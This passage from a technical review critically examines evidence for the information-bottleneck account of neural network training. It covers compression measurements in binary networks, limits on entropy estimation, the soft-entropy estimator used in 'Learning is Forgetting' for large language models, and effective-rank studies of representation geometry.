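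This benchmark suits binary networks better than a linear-Gaussian one because it also has binary variables and uses the same estimator. However, its variables are independent, while neurons in a trained layer usually depend on each other. Correlated neurons use fewer states, which makes counting easier, but an analyst cannot know in advance how many fewer.

### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Each run lasted 3,000 epochs. The activations in the fully connected hidden layers were binary, but the weights were ordinary numbers. Many of the set-ups differed only in the strength of weight decay. On the three image tasks, they used the 10,000 test images to measure layers of 10 neurons, which have 1,024 possible states.

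They defined the compression factor as

(peak I(X;T) − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / peak I(X;T).

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. Every group of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority of experiments the factor was at least 25%. One MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, so its last hidden layer had nearly collapsed to ten states, one for each digit.

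This is good evidence that binary networks lose information during training, but weaker evidence for a second phase. The factor is positive whenever information peaks before the end of training, even if it is rising again in the final epochs. In the three networks that Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, the peak came in the first epoch. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the information loss happened before the layer had gained much information about the labels.

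The early peak occurs because a binary neuron responds only to the sign of its input, so even small random weights produce a wide variety of states. Binary networks therefore start with a lot of information that they can lose during training, while linear students with small initial weights start with almost none. In both cases, whether an experiment shows compression depends largely on the network's initial state.

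To see whether compression helps, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between the information a layer retained about the input at the end of training and the network's accuracy on held-out data. A negative correlation favours the bottleneck account, since it means that networks that retained less information tended to be more accurate. The table gives some of the results for the last hidden layer.

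| Task | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
| 2017 task | Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons | +0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | Layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | +0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck networks of several widths | +0.86 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are significantly positive, 4 are significantly negative and 3 are not significant. All four layers measured on the 2017 task, where the account got its first support, have positive correlations.

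The count makes the account look worse than it should. The highest correlation, +0.86, comes from networks with a narrow layer of 2 to 10 neurons just before the measured layer. Two binary neurons have only four states, so a network with a two-neuron bottleneck can recognise at most four of the ten kinds of clothing. Its low information and low accuracy have the same cause, and neither is evidence of whether discarding irrelevant details helps. The same problem affects three other positive correlations, from the remaining bottleneck networks and from "hourglass" networks, which widen again after the narrow layer.

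Most of the other correlations compare networks with different amounts of weight decay, which can affect information and accuracy separately. In the MNIST network with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay unexpectedly increased the information and reduced the accuracy. In the FashionMNIST network with a correlation of +0.77, both rose at first and then fell together. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that choosing different weight decay strengths could reverse the sign of a correlation. They explain that a layer can have little information either because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has failed to learn the task, and I(X;T) alone doesn't distinguish the two.

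### Would an 8-bit layer need 10³⁵ samples?

Nothnagel and Geiger also criticise the quantised networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of eight 8-bit neurons has 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate of its entropy would need about 10³⁵ samples. They accept that a layer with little information uses far fewer states, but argue that nobody knows the true entropy beforehand. They add that estimates close to log₂ N early in training suggest there are too few samples.

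The figure of 10³⁵ comes from a theorem by Wu and Yang about the worst case over all distributions with k possible states. Leaving out constants, it gives three thresholds:

| Number of samples | What becomes possible | For k = 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| k/log k | The best possible estimator starts to work | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| k | The plug-in estimator starts to work | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| k²/log² k | The plug-in estimator is about as good as any other | 10³⁵ |

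Nothnagel and Geiger used the last threshold as the requirement for a reliable estimate, which is far too strict for a layer this large. But no dataset has close to 4 × 10¹⁷ samples, so correcting the figure doesn't make the estimate reliable.

The objection doesn't apply to part of the work, because Lorenzen and colleagues were not always estimating. They state that they treat the dataset as the whole distribution of inputs and leave out any uncertainty from sampling. This is correct for the 2017 task, because its 4,096 equally likely patterns are all the inputs that exist, and the researchers ran every one through the network. A layer can then be in at most 4,096 states, however many its neurons would allow, and counting how often each state occurs gives the exact entropy. The objection therefore doesn't affect the results for tanh and ReLU on this task, or the conclusion that the compression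 in the last hidden layer was real.

Nothnagel and Geiger could have used the same method on the 2017 task, running all 4,096 patterns to get exact information values for every layer. They used only the 800 or so validation patterns, and they warn that this is too few for their layers of 8 and 10 neurons.

On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues calculate exactly how far a layer separates the 70,000 images in the dataset. Nothnagel and Geiger want to know how much information the layer carries about handwritten digits in general, of which those images are only a sample. Using the bottleneck account to explain how networks handle images they have never seen requires the second quantity.

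The answers can be very different. Suppose a layer uses 2³⁰ equally likely states early in training and 2²⁰ later, so that it loses 10 bits. Among 70,000 images, only about two pairs would share a state at first, and about 2,300 later. The entropy over the dataset would fall only from 16.10 bits to 16.03. So the wider MNIST networks, which stayed near the maximum, kept nearly all the images in the dataset apart, but they could still have lost a lot of information about digits in general. Lorenzen and colleagues interpret the result as showing that they lost little.

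Even in the narrowest MNIST layer, the amount of compression for new images is uncertain, because the layer's two 8-bit neurons have 65,536 possible states, almost as many as there are images in the dataset. Slight compression certainly occurred on the dataset itself.

### How wide a layer can be

Nothnagel and Geiger's rule is too strict for large layers, but their limits of 7 binary neurons for 800 samples and 10 for 10,000 are sensible because the expected shortfall in the entropy estimate at those sizes is only about 0.1 bits. Better estimators would help a little. If we ignore constants, Wu and Yang's lowest threshold allows about 17 binary neurons with 10,000 samples and about 24 with a million, so a hundred times as much data adds seven neurons. Enumerating every input avoids the limit, but only for tasks as small as the one from 2017.

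Ordinary ReLU networks also contain a discrete variable, the pattern of which neurons are on and which are off. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses these patterns to measure information about the label, though not I(X;T). It also introduces a warning sign called occupancy, the number of different patterns divided by the number of samples. When occupancy is close to 1, nearly every sample has its own pattern, and the estimate approaches the full entropy of the labels whatever the network has learned. Of four standard corrections for this problem, one overcorrected by several bits and the other three hardly changed the estimate.

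On MNIST images reduced to 10 numbers each, the method worked for networks with three layers of 3, 5 or 7 neurons, but with layers of 50 neurons nearly every image had its own activation pattern. The results can be misleading in wider networks. For example, a network with three layers of 25 neurons was trained on shuffled labels in a task with seven classes. It classified only 15.9% of new examples correctly, which is close to guessing, but its activation patterns still appeared to carry 2.43 of the 2.64 bits needed to identify the true class.

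## What measurements in large language models show

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer represents each token by an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers that also reflects the text before it. Counting states is infeasible in layers this wide, so Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a different estimator to follow the training of models with up to 32 billion weights. They concluded that such models "learn an optimal compression of the data on which they are trained". If they are right, the two phases of the 2017 experiment also occur in networks in everyday use.

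### The soft-entropy estimator

For each layer, the estimator works as follows:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1, which places it on a sphere and leaves only its direction.
2. Choose 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. Calculate the cosine between the embedding and each reference point, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Give each point a weight proportional to exp(cosine/ε), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The number ε, called the temperature, controls how widely the weights spread.
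4. Average the weights over all the embeddings. This gives 100 probabilities, whose entropy is the soft entropy of the layer.
5. Divide by log 100, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.

Repeating the last two steps with only the embeddings of token x gives H(T|X=x). The mutual information is then I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X=x).

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, so the sphere is a circle, with three reference points at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and ε set to 0.5. The text contains "cat" and "dog" equally often, and every "cat" embedding points at 0 degrees and every "dog" embedding at 120. The cosines for "cat" are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The weights for "dog" are 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045. The two sets of weights average to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.045, which has an entropy of 1.22 bits. Each word's weights have an entropy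 of 0.53 bits, so I(X;T) is 0.69 bits. Dividing by log₂ 3 gives a normalised value of 0.44.

The direction identifies the word perfectly, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. The estimate is lower because soft weights amount to choosing a reference point at random, and someone who sees only the chosen point will sometimes guess the wrong word. Soft entropy is therefore another convention for adding noise, and the temperature sets the noise level.

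This estimator avoids one weakness of fixed bins and fixed noise. Doubling every activation leaves the directions unchanged, so shrinking weights cannot be mistaken for compression. But adding the same vector to every embedding, which is just as reversible, does change the directions. If we add a vector of length 5 pointing at 0 degrees to every embedding in the example, "cat" stays at 0 degrees and "dog" moves to 11 degrees. The estimate drops from 0.69 bits to about 0.002, even though the next layer could subtract the vector.

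The estimate also cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per layer, because it uses 100 reference points. Among the finished models that Conklin and colleagues examined, the highest normalised I(X;T) for single tokens was 0.15, which is about 1 bit. One bit is only enough to tell two equally common tokens apart, and these models have vocabularies of tens of thousands. At this temperature, the estimator evidently misses most of the information a layer carries.

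### Tests against known entropies

The estimator comes from a doctoral thesis, Conklin (2025), *Information Structure in Mappings*, which tested it on Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, averaging each result over 1,000 randomly generated distributions. A Gaussian has a differential entropy, while the estimator gives the entropy of a choice among reference points, so Conklin converted one into the other by treating each point as a bin with a width. The errors were consistently small. They were smaller than those of ordinary binning, but slightly larger than those of a clustering method in the higher dimensions.

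Conklin acknowledges that the conversion may add errors, and that mixtures of Gaussians would be more like the layers of a real model. But there is stronger reason to doubt the conversion. A Gaussian with 256 independent dimensions of variance 1 has a differential entropy of 524 bits. A choice among 100 points can account for at most 6.6 of those bits, so the rest must come from the bin widths. Doubling the scale of the distribution would add 256 bits to the differential entropy without changing any direction, so the soft entropy would stay the same. Good agreement in this test is therefore weak evidence that the soft entropy is accurate.

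The test also concerned entropy and not mutual information, and it stopped at 256 dimensions, whereas the largest model whose training Conklin and colleagues followed has 5,120 numbers in each embedding. In that many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine between an embedding and a random point is typically about 0.014, so at a fixed temperature the weights would become nearly equal whatever the embeddings were doing. Conklin and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature to the number of dimensions d, using approximately

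ε = 1/√(2d log m),

where m is the number of reference points and log is the natural logarithm. For 5,120 dimensions and 100 points, ε is about 0.0046. They derived this by requiring that the most concentrated distribution possible, with all the embeddings pointing the same way, should differ from an even spread by exactly log m, the largest difference that m points can register. This makes models of different widths more comparable, but it is a mathematical argument about the range of the estimate, not a comparison with known values.

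So *Learning is Forgetting* goes too far in stating that the estimator "has been shown to converge to the true entropy of a distribution". Elsewhere in the paper, Conklin and colleagues claim only to have found a quantity that is useful for comparing models on the same data, not the entropy of a model's true distribution. When they checked the main result under other settings, the trajectory had the same overall shape with 50 reference points as with 100, and with two other collections of text.

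### Replacing the whole text with a few tokens

In a language model, the input X is all the text up to the current token, and the output Y is the text that follows. Y includes more than the next token because later predictions also use the current token's embedding, so training adjusts that embedding to help with them too. Neither variable can be used directly. Calculating H(T|X=x) requires many embeddings with the same x, and almost every long passage occurs only once.

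Conklin and colleagues therefore replaced X with the last one, two, three or four tokens, and Y with the same number of tokens after them. The embedding is always that of the current token. They stopped at four because longer sequences are too rare and require too much computation. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable, since the values stabilized by about 5,000 samples of text, and include four mainly for reference.

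They summarize a model mainly by a ratio they call optimality, I(T;Y)/I(X;T). It rose with sequence length, and they suggest that training puts pressure on models to represent tokens in context. But longer sequences repeat less often in a sample, which could also explain the rise. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each H(T|X=x) and each H(T|Y=y) would be the entropy of a single embedding's weights. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would then be equal, so optimality would be exactly 1 for any model, trained or not. Real samples contain some repeated sequences, but this effect still pushes optimality towards 1, and more strongly as sequences get longer.

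### The trajectory of OLMo2 7B

The research institute AI2 released checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) of its OLMo2 family of models. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of C4, a broad collection of web text, through the checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model.

At first, the model gained information about both the input and the output. Then, as its prediction error began to level off, I(X;T) for single tokens fell while I(T;Y) held steady. This resembles the pattern Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported for the 12-digit task. With sequences of three or four tokens, both quantities fell. Conklin and colleagues think this is because a stretch of text and its continuation come from nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

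The fall in OLMo2 was in the information that survives the soft assignment to reference points. The true mutual information between text and embeddings can't have fallen. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under conditions that the language model GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same set of embeddings. An earlier proof of this kind covered only models with random weights, before training, according to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). Because different texts produce different embeddings, the true mutual information is constant for any fixed collection of texts, just as it was 12 bits throughout the 2017 experiment.

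That could still be an interesting change, but it need not mean that the model was discarding anything, even approximately. When an embedding comes to carry more information about earlier words, its direction depends less on the current token, and the measured I(X;T) for single tokens falls. The same thing happened in the linear students, where a stronger relevant signal obscured an irrelevant one that had not weakened. Conklin's thesis describes most of language-model training as a slow process of this kind, in which embeddings of the same token spread out according to their context. The fall for three-token sequences does not rule out this explanation, because the model's context could include up to 512 tokens.

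Averaging over layers also hides changes in individual layers, which are what the bottleneck account describes. An average can fall because a few layers changed a lot or because all of them changed a little. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that language models have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and tend to inhibit compression from layer to layer. An average cannot show whether later layers compress despite these connections.

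Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, uses "compression" in a different sense, to describe how training turns trillions of words of text into billions of weights. This kind of compression happens whenever the training set is much larger than the model. It doesn't imply that a layer carries less and less information about its input text.

### Smaller models

The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo2 followed much the same path as the 7-billion-weight version. The 1-billion-weight version expanded as expected but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues concluded that models below 7 billion weights struggle to compress, but the results for two other model families in their appendix complicate that conclusion.

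| Model | Training tokens per weight, roughly | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 40 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillated, little compression |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but far from the supposed optimum |

In the Pythia family, only the smaller of the two models compressed. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger one had too little training, and that the smaller one had less data to compress than OLMo2 1B. The table fits that idea because the models that compressed are the ones in the middle. But this explanation was made after the fact and rests on five models. A researcher could test it directly by training one model on different amounts of text.

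### The line used as the bound

The dotted line in Conklin and colleagues' information planes is I(X;T) = I(T;Y), where optimality is 1. I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T), because a layer's information about the coming text comes only from the preceding text. They acknowledge that the true bottleneck curve generally lies below this line, but they could calculate it only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They used the line instead because all the models had far less information than the level at which the curve flattens out.

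The gap can be large well before that level. In the Gaussian example from the section on linear networks, a summary that keeps one bit about the input can hold at most 0.34 bits about the label. Even a perfect summary would therefore have an optimality of 0.34 and look badly inefficient.

A more basic problem is that the line is a bound only if X is all the text available to the layer. Suppose a model processes lists that repeat a single letter, half of them "A, A, A" and half "B, B, B", and we measure only at the commas. The current token is always a comma, so I(X;T) is zero. But an embedding that retains the letter before the comma also reveals the letter after it, so I(T;Y) can be 1 bit. When X is only the current token, a model can therefore move towards the line, or across it, by retaining more of the earlier text. Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and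 colleagues attribute to sparse data. We would expect optimality to rise as a model gets better at using context, whether or not it compresses anything.

### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models from six families, using their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The first three rows of the table use single tokens from C4.

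| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Only the correlation for optimality bears on the bottleneck account. It is moderate, but optimality measured on web text alone still predicted scores on unrelated tests. It did not predict instruction following, where the correlation was only 0.07. Models in the same family share much of their data and design, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases, and better models differ from worse ones in many ways besides their information. Conklin and colleagues also found that in better models, a smaller share of the information is about the current token and a larger share is about the few tokens before it. Better use of context explains this at least as well as compression does.

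The higher figure, 0.76, is the correlation for preference information, which has little to do with compression. Conklin and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, and measured how much a model's embeddings reveal about which was preferred. A higher value means that the model has retained more of this information. The preferred responses were often more relevant or more correct, as the paper notes, so the correlation may largely mean that models whose embeddings distinguish good answers from bad ones also tend to give good answers. Preference information did predict instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39. Training on human preferences consistently raised preference information in the Llama models, but among the Gemma models it did so only in the newest release.

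Conklin's thesis contains a better-controlled comparison, using 25 copies of BERT that differ only in their random starting weights. Conklin measured the soft entropy of each copy and compared it with accuracy after further training on specific tasks. Overall entropy had no significant correlation with accuracy on the two tasks that the thesis discusses in detail. The correlation was 0.04 for judging whether one sentence entails another and −0.15 for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The share of information about context had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on the first task, and the share about single tokens had a correlation of 0.25 on the second. On these tasks, accuracy was more strongly correlated with the kind of information a model held than with the total amount. Conklin did not measure optimality here, so these results don't contradict the result for the 47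 models, but they also don't support the idea that a more compressed model does better.

### Effective rank and other measures of geometry

Other researchers have also seen language models expand and contract during training, using measures that make no claim to be mutual information. The most detailed account is by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They took the last layer's embedding of the last token in each text and calculated the share pᵢ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

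exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which is roughly the number of directions the embeddings use. Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Li and colleagues found three phases in OLMo and Pythia models. The effective rank collapsed at the start of training, then grew two- or threefold, and then declined. During the growth, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the decline. The bottleneck account predicts this sort of link between compression and generalisation, but Li and colleagues stress that their findings are mainly correlational.

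They also reproduced the phases in a small linear model. The final decline appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others, the embeddings had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, and the model was trained with the usual loss rather than squared error. These three conditions could explain the decline without saturating activations or random updates.

Several other studies find a broadly similar pattern. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) finds that a measure of dimension in Pythia 1.4B drops, recovers and then falls again late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) finds that effective rank follows Li and colleagues' last two phases, though at different times in different layers. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports repeated cycles instead of a single phase. At some points in training, the updates that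 reduce prediction error also reduce a matrix-based entropy, and at others they increase it. Li and colleagues also saw hints of further phases late in the training of OLMo2 7B.

*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) measured the entropy of the embeddings within a single prompt, which reflects how varied they are, using prompts of 512 random tokens. Early in training, this entropy was the same in every layer of a Pythia model, and later it fell near the final layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) shows that repeating tokens in a prompt sharply lowers the same kind of entropy in the middle layers. This entropy therefore describes variety within one text, whereas I(X;T) measures how well T distinguishes different inputs.

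The studies disagree, however, about which models compress. Li and colleagues report all three phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion weights and in OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training and that OLMo2 1B compressed little. Both findings can be right, because effective rank depends on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions. The studies also covered different layers: Li and colleagues tracked mainly the last layer, while Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers.

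A low effective rank is not always a good sign either. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the final weight matrix, which turns embeddings into predictions, and found that a higher effective rank generally went with a lower loss on text like the training data, but not consistently on other kinds of text.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a falling effective rank need not mean a loss of information. They took fully trained models and kept only the 10 directions with the most variance. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions dropped from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia 1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo2 7B. When they instead removed only those 10 directions, accuracy hardly changed. The variance was concentrated in a few directions, but the others still held the information needed to answer the questions.
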